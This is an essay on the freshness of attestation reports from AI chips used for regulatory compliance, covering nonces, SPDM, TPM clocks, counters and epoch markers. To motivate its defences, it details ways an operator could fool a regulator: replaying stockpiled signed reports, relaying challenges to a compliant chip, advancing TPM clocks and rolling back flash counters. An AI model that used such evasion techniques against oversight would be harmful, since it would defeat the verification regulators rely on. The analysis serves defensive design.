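# Freshness, replay and relay attacks in the attestation of AI chips

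## What a signed chip report proves, and to whom

Remote attestation lets one computer show another what hardware it is and what software it has loaded. Recent AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models, can do this by producing an attestation report. The report describes the chip's identity, firmware and settings, and the chip signs it with a key stored inside it. NVIDIA, the leading maker of these chips, offers the feature mainly to customers who want proof that a graphics processor (GPU) is authentic and unmodified before they send it private data.

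Governments have a different use for attestation. Chip-signed reports seem like a cheap way to check compliance with restrictions on where advanced chips may go, or what their owners may do with them, without sending an inspector to every data center. In the United States, a bill called the Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track where their advanced processors are (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). What a regulator learns from a report depends on who could have interfered before it arrived, which in this case is the chip's owner.

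### Measurements, signatures and certificates

A stranger who has never seen the chip and receives only a file from its owner first needs a compact description of what the chip has loaded, called a measurement. To produce it, the chip runs its firmware through a hash function, which turns input of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Nobody can feasibly construct a second input with the same hash, and changing one bit of the firmware gives a completely different hash. The stranger can compare the hash with a list of approved ones without reading the code.

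Chips start up in stages, and each stage measures the next. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues at the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, gives the example of a device whose read-only startup code measures the bootloader, which then measures the operating system kernel. Chips commonly record these measurements in a register that software can only extend: the new value is H(old value ‖ measurement), where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. Malicious code that loads late can add entries, but it cannot remove the one that recorded its own loading. Nothing measures the read-only code that runs first, so anyone checking the report has to trust the manufacturer about that layer.

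Anyone can copy a hash from the approved list, so a hash alone proves nothing. The chip therefore signs its report with a private key it holds, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text. If the owner alters one character of the report in transit, the check fails.

The stranger still doesn't know where the public key came from. As Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, without a certificate chain we know only that some key signed the hash. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given party. The manufacturer certifies the device identity key, which it fixes in the chip at the factory, and that key certifies the attestation key, which signs reports. The stranger follows the signatures up to a root key from the manufacturer that the stranger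 already holds, and checks whether the manufacturer has revoked any certificate along the way. The source of the root also matters. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) note in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of NVIDIA's system, that the checking software discards the root certificate it gets from the driver and uses its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false root and a false chain beneath it.

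### Who plays which part

Birkholz and colleagues split the work of attestation into roles. The attester, typically a device, produces the report, which they call evidence. The verifier appraises it. The relying party acts on the verifier's result, for instance by admitting the device to a network. The manufacturer usually fills two more roles. As endorser, it vouches that the device can measure and sign properly, and as reference value provider, it publishes the hashes that good firmware should produce.

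One company can hold several of these roles, as NVIDIA does for its own chips. NVIDIA certifies the keys, publishes the reference values, answers queries about revoked certificates and runs an online service that checks reports. When a customer asks Intel's attestation service about a machine with an NVIDIA GPU, Intel checks its own processor's report but forwards the GPU's part to NVIDIA. A regulator that also sent GPU reports to NVIDIA would depend on the manufacturer for the keys, the list of good firmware and the verdict.

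The verifier's verdict must also reach the parties that rely on it. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the verifier returns its verdict to the device, which may store it and show it to any number of relying parties. In their background-check model, the relying party receives the raw report and forwards it to the verifier. A suspicious regulator will prefer the background check, or appraise the report in-house, because a verdict stored by the owner can go stale just as a stored report can.

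Writers on AI governance divide the roles differently, which can mislead. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to check compliance through hardware, calls the developer who wants to demonstrate something about a workload the "attester" and the regulator the "verifier". *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) similarly has a prover, who operates the computing cluster, and a verifier, who audits it. Calling the regulator the verifier is harmless, since a regulator who checks reports and acts on them fills both roles. Calling the developer the attester is riskier because it merges the chip with the company that owns it, and the scheme depends on trusting the chip without trusting the company.

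### What a GPU's report holds

Gu and colleagues extracted reports from an NVIDIA H100, a data-center GPU. The report has 64 measurement records, each containing the measurement's type, its size, and a hash of some component or configuration. Another block of data identifies the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU board. The GPU signs the report with its attestation key. The verifier checks the certificate chain and the signature, reads the two version numbers, downloads NVIDIA's signed files of reference values for those versions, and compares the records with the permitted hashes. If any record doesn't match, the verifier can conclude that the GPU is not in the expected state.

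NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results of this procedure. Most entries record whether a check passed: whether the signature verified, whether the certificates were valid and unrevoked, whether the measurements matched, and whether the report contains the nonce, a number the verifier sent with its request so that it could tell the report is new. Others describe the chip: the hardware model, an identifier for the individual device, the driver and VBIOS versions, whether secure boot is on, and whether debugging is enabled.

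The list has no entry for the GPU's owner or for the server or building that houses it. The closest entry is an optional one for the GPU's links to the switches that connect it to other GPUs.

The "driver" measurements in the list also cover less than their name suggests. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reports loading a modified kernel module, the part of the driver that runs on the host computer, and being surprised that the check still passed. According to the reply, the GPU signs measurements of its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it. It does not measure the host's driver, which needs a separate check through the CPU. The reply does not list the program that the GPU is running among the things measured, so a flawless report is compatible with any training run.

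### When the operator is the suspect

The designers of these systems set out to protect cloud customers from the companies that host their work. In cloud confidential computing, a customer rents a machine from a company it does not fully trust and works inside a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts against the rest of the host. In its *Trust & Threat Model*, NVIDIA promises protection against an administrator who reads the customer's memory, and more broadly against anyone with privileged access to the infrastructure. It excludes physical attacks and side channels (leaks through timing, power use and the like). Gu and colleagues assume a stronger attacker, who has physical access to the host, controls its boot firmware and operating system, and can tamper with traffic between CPU and GPU, flash the GPU's firmware, and remove a GPU or reassign it to another virtual machine.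 They exclude an attacker who opens the chip package and probes the wiring inside.

A regulator faces a different opponent: the operator, meaning whoever owns or runs the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a threat model "in which the users themselves could be attackers". The operator possesses every machine and carries every message between the chips and the verifier.

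A regulator is in a weaker position than a cloud customer when relying on a signed chip report. The customer's software runs inside the confidential virtual machine, beside the GPU, and it requests and checks the report. The regulator may have no software on site and sees only what the operator's network delivers. The customer also wants the check to be accurate, because its own data is at stake. Where the operator is also the developer, there may be nobody on site who wants the regulator to learn the truth.

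Trust in a report also depends on who holds the device. Birkholz and colleagues observe that holding a device makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier may reasonably trust machines on its own premises and distrust the same model on someone else's. This reason for distrust applies to all the machines the regulator checks, since other parties hold them.

The regulator is better placed to deal with missing reports. Confidential computing can't stop an operator from switching a chip off or dropping a message. But under RFC 9334, a relying party assumes a device is not compliant until a good result arrives, and a regulator who adopts that default can treat a missing report as a failed check.

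O'Gara and colleagues rank attackers on a scale taken from earlier work by Aarne and others. Attackers at the bottom spend little and are very averse to discovery, those in the middle will spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, and those at the top will spend heavily and do not care who finds out. Grinding open a chip belongs toward the expensive end. Storing a file or forwarding a message to a different machine costs almost nothing and leaves no mark on the hardware, so even an operator at the bottom of the scale might try it.

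We assume for now that nobody can extract a chip's private key, that the firmware builds reports honestly, and that the manufacturer certifies only keys that sit in real chips. This is generous. Gloria Z considers key extraction by tapping the connections between chips "relatively low-hanging fruit" in a treaty setting, where the audited party has physical possession of the hardware. O'Gara and colleagues want rigorous tests of the existing security components, which were designed against other threats. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that inspectors and cameras have to watch chips that their owners could modify, whereas properly hardened chips could do their work in unknown locations. But the assumption is useful because it isolates the deceptions that hardening cannot prevent. The operator cannot forge or alter a report, but it can still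 store, delay or suppress one, choose which chip gets the verifier's question, and restart any chip at any time with any firmware that the manufacturer has signed and the chip still accepts.

### Chip A and chip B

Suppose an operator owns two accelerators of the same model, and a rule requires firmware that logs how each chip is used. Chip A runs that firmware, but chip B runs an earlier release, also signed by the manufacturer, that keeps no log. The verifier identifies chip B as the accelerator in a certain server, and it sends a request to that server to check the chip. The verifier receives a report with a valid signature and the approved measurements.

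A signed chip report raises four separate questions: is the chip genuine, is the report current, does it come from the device in question, and does the reported state still hold? A valid signature alone may not answer all four.

If the keys are secure, the signature and certificates establish that a genuine chip made the report, but little else. B is as genuine as A, so an honest, up-to-date report from B would also carry a valid signature. The operator would rather not send that report because it would include the measurements of the old firmware.

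A report is fresh if the chip made it recently enough for the decision that rests on it. A signature made last year still verifies today, unless a certificate has expired or the manufacturer has revoked one. The operator can therefore carry out a replay attack, which means presenting an old, genuine report as if it were new. This doesn't require breaking any cryptography, because a real chip signed the report. Suppose B ran the approved firmware in January, and the operator saved a report from it then. In June, B is back on the old release, but the operator sends the January report. That report contains B's identifier, so a verifier who checks only identifiers will accept it.

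Requiring a new report does not establish which device produced it. In a relay attack, the operator receives the verifier's live challenge for device B, passes it to device A, and returns A's genuine answer. The report is authentic and new, but it describes the wrong device.

A's report contains A's identifier, so a verifier will detect the mismatch if it has a reliable record that this server holds the chip with B's identifier. A verifier that accepts any healthy chip from the manufacturer will not detect it. Birkholz and colleagues warn against such policies, giving the example of a company that wants only its own laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop of the same make. They also require a secure association between the evidence and the environment it describes, so that nobody can trick a verifier into accepting claims from another, perhaps more trustworthy, environment. A record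 of identifiers only partly meets this requirement, because the record may be wrong if the operator compiles it or can later move chips between servers.

A report that is new and does come from B still describes B's state at the time of the measurements, which may be well before the signature. Birkholz and colleagues mention values that a device records at startup and signs only later, once it has a network connection and a nonce. The state can also change right after signing. They regard this race as unavoidable and aim only to narrow the gap to one the verifier will accept. In their setting the change might be an accident or an intrusion, but here the operator controls B's power switch and can load the approved firmware for the inspection, then restart B with the old release as soon as the report has been sent.

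## Nonces and the replay of old reports

The verifier can stop the operator from reusing chip B's January report in June by requiring the signed text to contain something the operator could not have known in January. This is usually a nonce, an unpredictable number that the verifier sends with its request and uses only once. Cryptographers call this method challenge-response.

### Challenge and response, step by step

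1. The verifier draws a random nonce r, notes the time t₀ and the chip it is asking about, and sends r to the operator.
2. The operator passes r to the chip.
3. The chip collects its measurements m and signs the two together, producing s = Sign(k, r ‖ m), where k is its attestation key.
4. The operator returns m, s and the chip's certificates, which reach the verifier at time t₁.
5. The verifier checks that s is a valid signature on its own copy of r joined to the m it received. It then checks the certificates, compares m with the approved values, and crosses r off its list so that no later report can use it.

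The operator gains nothing by tampering with the messages. If it changes r on the way to the chip, the chip signs the wrong number and the check fails, as it would for an altered report. Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues (2026) point out in *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols* that the nonce does not have to be secret. The operator may see r as soon as the verifier sends it, but must not be able to guess it earlier.

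If the check succeeds, the verifier can conclude that the chip made the signature between t₀ and t₁. A valid s means that the holder of k signed a text containing r. The signing almost certainly happened after t₀, because r is a long random number and nobody is likely to have picked it before the verifier drew it. It happened before t₁ because the signature had arrived by then.

The verifier uses its own clock to record when it sends the nonce and when it receives the answer, so the chip doesn't need a clock. But if the verifier accepts an answer to a nonce it sent three weeks ago, the signature may be three weeks old. Tschofenig and colleagues therefore let whoever issues a nonce attach an expiry time to it.

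The conclusion applies only to the signature. Birkholz and colleagues call the date that a nonce gives a report "rough", partly because it applies to the whole report and cannot show when the chip took each measurement. The nonce also does not show which chip signed the report, or which machine or building that chip was in, so it cannot stop the operator from relaying B's challenge to A.

### How long a nonce has to be

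The operator can improve its odds by collecting reports in advance. In January, while B still runs the approved firmware, the operator requests many reports from it, each with a different nonce, and stores them. The chip can't distinguish these requests from the verifier's. In June, when B is back on the old release, the verifier sends an n-bit nonce drawn at random from the 2ⁿ possible values. If the operator has stored q reports, the chance that one of them contains this nonce is at most q/2ⁿ.

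A 32-bit nonce has about 4.3 billion possible values. Suppose B can sign 100 reports a second. In one day the operator could collect 8.64 million reports, enough for a 0.2 percent chance of a successful replay. After 497 days it would have a report for every nonce. If the verifier accepts a report from any chip of the right model, a thousand chips could produce the full set in twelve hours. At four kilobytes a report, the set would take up about 17 terabytes, which fits on one large hard disk.

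An operator that has no answer for a particular nonce can also stay silent and blame the network. If the verifier then sends a new nonce, the operator gets another try. Over a hundred new nonces, the chance of getting one it can answer rises from 0.2 percent to about 18 percent. This is another reason for a verifier with short nonces to count a missing report as a failed check.

An attacker cannot practically prepare answers to 256-bit nonces in advance. A million chips that each signed a million reports a second for a thousand years would produce about 3 × 10²² answers. There are about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ possible nonces, so the chance that one of those answers would match a new nonce is roughly 3 × 10⁻⁵⁵.

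An operator that kept its honest answer to a nonce can also replay it if the verifier draws the same nonce again. The second nonce matches the first with probability 1/2ⁿ, the third matches one of the two earlier nonces with probability at most 2/2ⁿ, and so on up to (N − 1)/2ⁿ for the Nth. The sum of these, N(N − 1)/2ⁿ⁺¹ or about N²/2ⁿ⁺¹, is a good estimate of the chance of a repeat as long as it is well below one.

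A regulator that checks 10,000 chips a day with 32-bit nonces has a 1.2 percent chance of repeating a nonce on the first day. By the eighth day, a repeat is more likely than not. A repeat helps the operator only if the earlier answer came from a chip that the verifier will accept now. If the verifier requires B's identifier, only nonces sent to B matter, and the chance of a repeat in a year of daily checks on B is about 1 in 64,000. If a verifier issued a billion 256-bit nonces a second for a century, the chance of any repeat would be about 4 × 10⁻⁴¹.

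Tschofenig and colleagues require a nonce to have at least 64 bits of entropy, so that it is at least as hard to guess as the results of 64 coin tosses. The table compares the three lengths.

| Random bits in the nonce | Chance that one replay succeeds, with 8.64 million stored answers | Chance of a repeat among 10,000 nonces |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| 64 | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 3 × 10⁻¹² |
| 256 | 7 × 10⁻⁷¹ | 4 × 10⁻⁷⁰ |

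A 64-bit nonce is long enough to protect against stored answers, but a verifier that issued a billion of them would have a 2.7 percent chance of repeating one. The draft separately forbids reuse, which an issuer can enforce by keeping a list of the nonces it has sent.

### The measurement request in SPDM

NVIDIA's GPUs use SPDM, a protocol through which one component of a computer can authenticate another and request its measurements. DMTF, an industry association that writes standards for managing computers, defines the protocol in its *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification*. Several versions are in use. The details here are from version 1.2.4, of October 2025, while NVIDIA (2025) lists version 1.1 for its network devices.

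To get measurements, one component (the requester) sends a GET_MEASUREMENTS message to another (the responder). Its first four bytes are the protocol version, the code for this type of message, a set of flags, and a number that selects one measurement or all of them. If the requester sets the flag for a signature, the message must also contain a 32-byte nonce and one more byte that selects the certificate chain, which makes 37 bytes in all. Otherwise, the message has no nonce.

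The response contains the measurements, another 32-byte nonce, optional data from the manufacturer and, if the requester asked for one, the signature. This second nonce is a new number, not a copy of the requester's, and the responder should choose it at random. DMTF explains, for a related SPDM message, that the requester's nonce prevents replay and the responder's nonce prevents the requester from dictating the exact text that the responder's key will sign.

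The responder signs a log of the conversation, so its signature covers the requester's nonce. The log begins with the messages in which the two sides agreed on a version, capabilities and algorithms, followed by each measurement request and response in full, except for the signature itself. The requester builds its own log from the messages it sent and received, and verifies the signature against that. If the responder signed a request with a different nonce, the logs differ and verification fails.

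Signing takes time, so DMTF advises requesters to send a series of requests without asking for signatures and then ask for one signature on the whole series. Only the final request contains a nonce, so the signature also covers measurements that the responder supplied before it had seen the nonce. The responder can use a field in the response to report that an earlier measurement has since changed. Any other message between the two sides restarts the log, and the final signature does not cover measurements from before the restart. DMTF recommends that the requester verify the signature before using any of the measurements.

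### From the verifier to an NVIDIA GPU

*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for running AI workloads on rented machines, describes the exchange for an NVIDIA GPU, in which software inside the confidential virtual machine sends the nonce. The user who started the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* traced the request from the checking software to NVIDIA's management library and then to the driver, which sends an SPDM measurement request to a control processor on the GPU. Gu and colleagues think that a different processor on the GPU generates the report. NVIDIA has not published enough to settle this, but the nonce works the same way in either case.

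The library and the driver both run on the CPU side, and when a regulator requests a report, both belong to the operator. This does no harm as long as the regulator generated the nonce, because software that substitutes another number can only make the check fail.

Intel's service can check up to eight GPUs in one request (Intel, 2026). In Intel's sample result, two GPUs have the same nonce and different device identifiers. Sharing a nonce still protects against the replay of old reports, because no GPU could have signed it earlier. But the nonce cannot show that eight reports came from eight GPUs. An operator with one compliant GPU could submit its report eight times, so the verifier has to check that the device identifiers all differ.

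The sample also records a nonce check for the service that reports whether a certificate has been revoked. Without a nonce in the verifier's query, an operator who carries the messages could replay an old answer. If NVIDIA revoked a chip's certificate in March, for example, the operator could replay February's answer, in which the certificate was still good.

### How replay comes back

The arithmetic doesn't help if the verifier uses the nonce badly, and the chip cannot correct the mistake. DMTF says only that the requester "should" choose a random value, and a GPU that signs 32 random bytes will also sign 32 zero bytes.

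If the nonce is fixed, an operator can answer every check with one stored report. A nonce that changes predictably is hardly better. OpenBMC, an open-source project that makes firmware for the management controllers on server boards, has a function that requests signed SPDM measurements. The function takes a 32-byte nonce from the program that calls it, and according to the documentation, the value only has to be unique, so a serial number would qualify. If a regulator numbered its daily checks and used the numbers as nonces, an operator could collect next year's 365 answers in under four seconds, at the signing rate assumed above. Uniqueness keeps the verifier from repeating a nonce, but the nonce must also be unpredictable to prevent the operator from collecting answers in advance.

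A nonce can also be predictable even if it is long and looks random. Suppose the verifier's software generates 32 bytes using the current time in seconds as the starting value. An operator that knows the software and the day of the check has 86,400 candidates to consider, and its chip can sign all of them in less than fifteen minutes.

Shortening a nonce causes a similar problem. A server may contain several components that sign reports, and some may not accept nonces of the length the verifier sends. Tschofenig and colleagues allow such a component to receive a value derived from the original nonce, as long as the derivation preserves enough entropy and the verifier can repeat it. If a designer kept only the first four bytes, the component's nonce would again have just 32 bits, however long the original was.

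A verifier can also generate a good nonce but fail to compare it with the one in the report. This mistake is hard to make in a direct SPDM exchange, because the requester verifies the signature against its own log of the messages. A remote verifier instead receives a file. An NVIDIA report includes both the request and the response, so the January report contains the January request, and its signature is valid for that text. The verifier must therefore separately compare the nonce in the file with the one it sent. NVIDIA's attestation SDK has separate error codes for an invalid signature and a nonce mismatch, and a program that checks only for the first will accept the old report. A program will also accept it if it looks for the nonce in the response instead of the request and checks only that a random number is there, because SPDM responses always contain the responder's own nonce.

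The verifier must compare the nonce in the report with the one it issued for this particular request. If it accepts any unexpired nonce it has issued, the operator can answer a morning check honestly and submit the same report again in the afternoon.

A nonce outside the signed data gives no protection, since the operator can take the January report and write the June nonce next to it. Tschofenig and colleagues forbid the same error in certificate requests, which ask an authority to certify a new key. If a request contains an attestation report, the nonce must be inside that report and nowhere else in the request. The requester normally signs the whole request with the new key, but that signature shows that the software that assembled the request had the nonce, not that the chip had it when it signed the report.

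### When the operator checks its own chips

Gu et al. and Schambach et al. describe procedures in which the software that checks the GPU also generates the nonce. This works well for a cloud customer, who knows that nobody could have seen the nonce before because the customer's own software has just generated it.

The customer cannot pass this certainty on to anyone else. Suppose the operator runs the check itself and sends the regulator a complete record, with the nonce, the report, the certificates and a list of passed tests. The regulator can repeat each test and get the same results, but the operator may have chosen the nonce in January and saved it with the report. A random number carries no date, so the regulator cannot tell a record made in January from one made this morning. Even an honest operator cannot prove from the record alone that its check was recent.

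A verdict signed by a respected online service doesn't necessarily fix this. In Intel's procedure for checking a GPU on its own, the client software generates the 32-byte nonce, collects the report, and sends a request to Intel, which has NVIDIA verify the report. The result includes the nonce and whether it matched. NVIDIA defines a match as agreement between the nonce in the report and "the initial input to the GPU", but doesn't specify who supplied that input. If the client runs on the operator's machine, the operator supplied it. The operator could submit the January report with the January nonce, and they would match. A June date on the verdict would then show when the service checked the report, which could be five months after the chip signed it.

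The regulator avoids these problems by generating its own nonce and getting it to the chip before the chip signs. The operator's software can still collect the report, and an outside service can still check it. If a customer wants assurance from the same report, the chip can sign a hash of the regulator's and customer's nonces, H(r ‖ c), in the nonce field. Each party then recomputes the hash and needs to know only that its own nonce was random. Some protocols put a hash of a session key in the same field to link the report to a connection.

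### Who should issue the nonce

If one party appraises the report and another acts on the verdict, either could generate the nonce. Tschofenig and colleagues address this case in an Internet Engineering Task Force draft (work in progress, May 2026). A device requests a certificate for a new key, and the certificate authority wants evidence that the key is in secure hardware. The authority relies on the verdict but may leave the appraisal to a separate verifier. A certificate request is normally a single message, so the authority has no chance to send a challenge. The draft therefore adds an earlier exchange in which the device asks the authority for a nonce.

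The authority can get the nonce from the verifier and pass it on, or it can generate the nonce itself and give it to the verifier, either ahead of time or with the report. It can also have the verifier copy the nonce from the report into the verdict, and then make the comparison itself. The draft leaves the choice among these to whoever deploys the system.

A regulator that sends reports to the manufacturer for appraisal has more reason to care who draws the nonce. If the manufacturer's service draws and checks it, the regulator depends on that service for freshness as well as for the keys and the list of good firmware. If the regulator draws the nonce and finds it in the signed verdict, it still relies on the service to have copied the nonce from a properly signed report, but it no longer has to trust the service's random numbers, record-keeping or age limit for reports. A regulator that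 also receives the raw report can verify the signature over the nonce itself. The party whose decision depends on a recent report should draw the nonce, or at least see and compare it.

The issuer of a nonce must remember it until the answer arrives or the time runs out. Tschofenig and colleagues warn that an attacker could ask a certificate authority for huge numbers of nonces and never use them, and they recommend short lifetimes and a cap on how many can be outstanding. This is a smaller worry for a regulator that decides when to send a challenge, and ten thousand outstanding nonces of 32 bytes take up only 320 kilobytes.

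The certificate that the authority issues does not contain the nonce, so anyone who sees it later can tell that the authority was satisfied when it issued the certificate, but cannot repeat the freshness check. The certificate may remain valid for years after the report behind it has gone stale.

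## Timestamps, counters and epoch markers

A nonce works only if the verifier can get a message to the chip shortly before the chip signs. A secure site may rule this out by sending data through a one-way link that physically cannot carry anything back. Some chips may also spend months without a network connection, and their reports leave the building on a storage device. Nonces are also harder to manage in very large fleets. A verifier that checks a million chips every hour has to send about 278 nonces a second, and if many servers share the work, a report may reach a server that has no record of its nonce.

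The chip can instead date its report with a clock time, the next number from a counter, or a value broadcast to the whole fleet. These methods require fewer messages, but they give the operator something new to manipulate.

### Reports with a timestamp

The chip can read a clock and include the time in what it signs. Let t₁ be the time in the report, t₂ the time on the verifier's clock when it checks the report, W the greatest age it will accept, and ε the largest error it allows between the two clocks. In RFC 9334, Birkholz and colleagues give a rule that amounts to accepting the report if

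t₂ − t₁ ≤ W + ε.

If W is one hour and ε is five minutes, a report stamped 10:00 passes until 11:05. Without the extra five minutes, the verifier could reject a report only 58 minutes old from an honest chip with a slow clock. But the allowance also lets older reports pass. If the chip's clock is five minutes fast, a report stamped 10:00 was signed at 9:55, so an accepted report can be up to 70 minutes old, or W + 2ε.

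The verifier should also reject any report whose timestamp is more than ε ahead of the verifier's clock. Otherwise, a report dated next year would pass the age check, because its age is negative and therefore less than an hour.

Unlike a nonce, a timestamp can show when an individual measurement was recorded. If the chip attaches one to each measurement, the verifier can tell a value recorded this morning from one recorded at startup three weeks ago.

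A timestamp shows that a report is fresh only if the operator cannot set the clock. Birkholz and colleagues note that in many trusted execution environments, the protected areas of a processor that run sensitive code, the only available clock is outside the protected area. Suppose that in January, while chip B runs the approved firmware, the operator sets the clock to noon on 15 June, requests a report and sets the clock back. At noon on 15 June, with B on the old release, the operator sends that report. Its signature is genuine and its timestamp matches the current time, but B no longer runs the firmware it describes. At 100 signatures a second, the operator could prepare a report for every hour of the coming year in under 90 seconds.

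To make old reports look new, the operator needs the chip's clock to be ahead of the true time. This is harder if the chip sets its clock only from messages signed by a time server. The operator can delay or replay those messages, but it cannot produce one with a future date, and a late message only puts the clock behind, which makes the chip's reports look older than they are. To put the clock ahead, the operator would have to speed up the circuit that keeps time between messages.

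Commercial time-stamping authorities will sign a hash of any file together with the current time. Stamping a finished report doesn't show that the report is recent, because a report made in January can still be stamped in June. To show that it is recent, the authority's signed time must go into the report before the chip signs it.

### The clock in a TPM

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip on many computer motherboards, has its own clock and produces a type of attestation report called a quote. A TPM 2.0 quote contains measurements, the verifier's nonce, the clock reading and two counts of interruptions. It also contains a flag called "safe", as Oliver (2018) observes in *tpm2_quote and "safe"*.

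Arch Linux's manual page *tpm2_readclock(1)* defines the TPM's clock as the number of milliseconds the TPM has had power since it was last cleared, an operation that erases the owner's data. It defines the reset count as the number of TPM resets since then, which indirectly counts reboots. The restart count covers lesser interruptions, such as suspending and resuming the machine.

The TPM's clock stops when the machine is off, so it does not track the calendar date. But the verifier can tie it to real time with a single nonce, and Birkholz and colleagues describe hybrids of this kind. Suppose a quote containing the verifier's nonce arrives on 1 March with the clock at 5,000 hours, and a later quote without a nonce has the clock at 5,240 hours. The TPM has run for 240 hours since the first quote, so it cannot have signed the second before 11 March. Any time it spent switched off makes the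 true date later.

The operator can move the clock forward. *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2014), from TCG, the industry association that defines TPMs, includes reference code for the command that sets the clock. In that code, the command rejects any value below the current one but accepts higher values up to a distant limit. The owner can authorize this command, so on 1 March the operator could advance the clock by ten days and immediately obtain a quote dated 11 March. The operator cannot move the clock back without clearing the TPM, which resets the clock to zero. The next quote with a nonce will therefore contain a clock reading that is either too high or lower than before, but the verifier cannot detect the change until it receives that quote.

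Cutting the power can also set a TPM's clock back slightly, because the TPM saves the clock to permanent memory only at intervals and may resume from an earlier value. The "safe" flag is on only if the TPM has never reported a clock value higher than the present one. In TCG's code, an improper shutdown turns the flag off.

A TPM on the motherboard cannot date a report that a GPU signs with its own key, so the GPU would need its own clock. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, writes that all AI chips can count clock cycles and probably have several hardware clocks, which designers could compare to detect tampering. Like the TPM's clock, a cycle count measures how long the chip has run. To recover the date after a power cut, a chip needs a clock with its own battery or a trusted time source. Petrie also describes the public documentation of AI chips' security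 features as quite limited. Birkholz and colleagues expect a manufacturer to vouch for any clock that others will rely on. Until a manufacturer vouches for a particular accelerator's clock, a regulator should treat its timestamps as unverified claims by the operator.

### A counter proves order, not time

A monotonic counter needs no clock. Each time the chip signs a report, it adds one to a stored number and includes the new number in the signed text. The verifier stores the highest number it has accepted from each chip and rejects any report with an equal or lower number. This stops simple replay: once the verifier has accepted report 501, the operator cannot reuse it or submit report 500.

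The verifier can conclude that the chip signed report 501 after report 500, but not that it signed report 501 today. Suppose chip A runs the approved firmware on 1 March, and the operator has it sign a hundred reports, numbered 501 to 600, in one second. The operator then restarts A with the old release and sends the verifier one report a day. Each report has a valid signature, approved measurements and a number one higher than the previous day's. The reports last until 8 June, and until then the verifier believes that A complies.

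A TPM's clock would make this harder. Quotes signed in the same second have the same reset count and clock readings about ten milliseconds apart, whereas quotes produced a day apart on a running machine would have readings a day apart. To fake that difference, the operator would have to advance the clock by a day before each signature.

An occasional nonce also limits the damage. If the verifier sends one on 9 April, after accepting report 539, the operator has to load the approved firmware on A and have it sign a new report, which will be number 601. Once the verifier has accepted 601, the remaining 61 stored reports are useless. The jump from 539 to 601 also indicates that A signed reports that never reached the verifier, although this may be innocent if customers can request reports from the same chip. The operator can start a new stockpile the next day, but it will be useful for at most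 the time between two nonces.

### Where to keep the number

A counter has to survive a power cut, or the operator could reset it by switching the chip off. It also has to be stored where the operator cannot write. Ordinary flash memory is unsuitable because the operator can copy its contents and later put the copy back, which is called a rollback.

Suppose a chip numbers the entries in its usage log and keeps the latest number in flash memory. The operator copies the memory after entry 500, then runs a forbidden job, which the chip records as entries 501 to 520. The operator then restores the copy, and the chip numbers its next entries from 501. The verifier receives an unbroken log with no trace of the job. Signing the stored number does not prevent this, as Petrie points out for a similar record, because the old contents also have a valid signature.

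Some chips have eFuses or antifuses, elements that the chip can change only once. A counter can use up one of them at each step. Petrie guesses that an existing AI chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits in this kind of memory. If each report advanced the counter by one step, hourly reports would use up a hundred bits in just over four days.

A designer could save bits by using one only when the chip starts and keeping a second count in working memory that returns to zero at each start. The pair of numbers still puts reports in order, since the 1,200th report after the seventh start comes before the first report after the eighth. The operator could use up the bits by restarting the chip a hundred times. Once they run out, the chip must refuse to sign rather than reuse a number.

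Chips that block outdated firmware already need a similar counter to store the lowest version they will still accept. Petrie infers from NVIDIA's product documentation that the H100 has suitable protected memory, but does not infer how much of it is free. A report that includes this lowest version remains useful long after the chip signs it. If a January report proves that B will not load anything older than version 9, and that minimum cannot fall, then B cannot load version 8 in June. A verifier needs fresh reports only for facts that the operator can reverse, such as which of the permitted versions B is running.

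### One value for the whole fleet

An epoch marker is a value that one sender distributes to many devices at intervals. Each chip includes the latest marker in its report, and the verifier checks that the marker is current. Only the sender needs a clock. RFC 9334 describes the method in general terms. *Epoch Markers* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, July 2026), an Internet Engineering Task Force draft, defines formats for the values and calls the sender the Epoch Bell.

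An epoch marker that is a long random number works like a nonce that everyone shares. If the verifier stops accepting the 10:00 marker at 11:00, no accepted report is more than an hour old. The marker does not show when within the hour the chip signed the report, so the operator can collect a report at 10:01 and hold it until 10:59. Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues warn that long intervals let a device produce a report in a good state and release it later, while short ones cause the verifier to reject genuine reports from distant devices.

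The method may not need new hardware. The draft allows a marker to go into an existing nonce field, and an NVIDIA GPU will sign any 32 bytes it receives there.

Some of the draft's formats are times or counters, which anyone can predict. If this hour's marker is 1041, the operator can have a chip sign 1042 and 1043 in advance. The sender must therefore sign each of these markers, and the chip's report must cover that signature as well as the number, because the operator cannot produce the sender's signature.

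Another format, the epoclet, is for a verifier with many servers. The servers share a secret key and use it to compute an authentication code for the current time. Any server can recompute the code when a report comes back, so it needs no record of what the others sent. An epoclet is 44 to 64 bytes, too long for the GPU's nonce field, but the GPU could sign a 32-byte hash of it if the epoclet itself accompanied the report.

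### Ten thousand chips and an hourly marker

Suppose a regulator broadcasts one random 32-byte marker to 10,000 chips every hour. This takes 24 markers a day, whereas challenging each chip separately would take 240,000 nonces. Each chip still has to send back a report, and at four kilobytes each, the reports total 40 megabytes an hour. If the chips spread their reports evenly over the hour, about three arrive each second. If they all answer within ten seconds of the marker, the rate rises to about a thousand a second.

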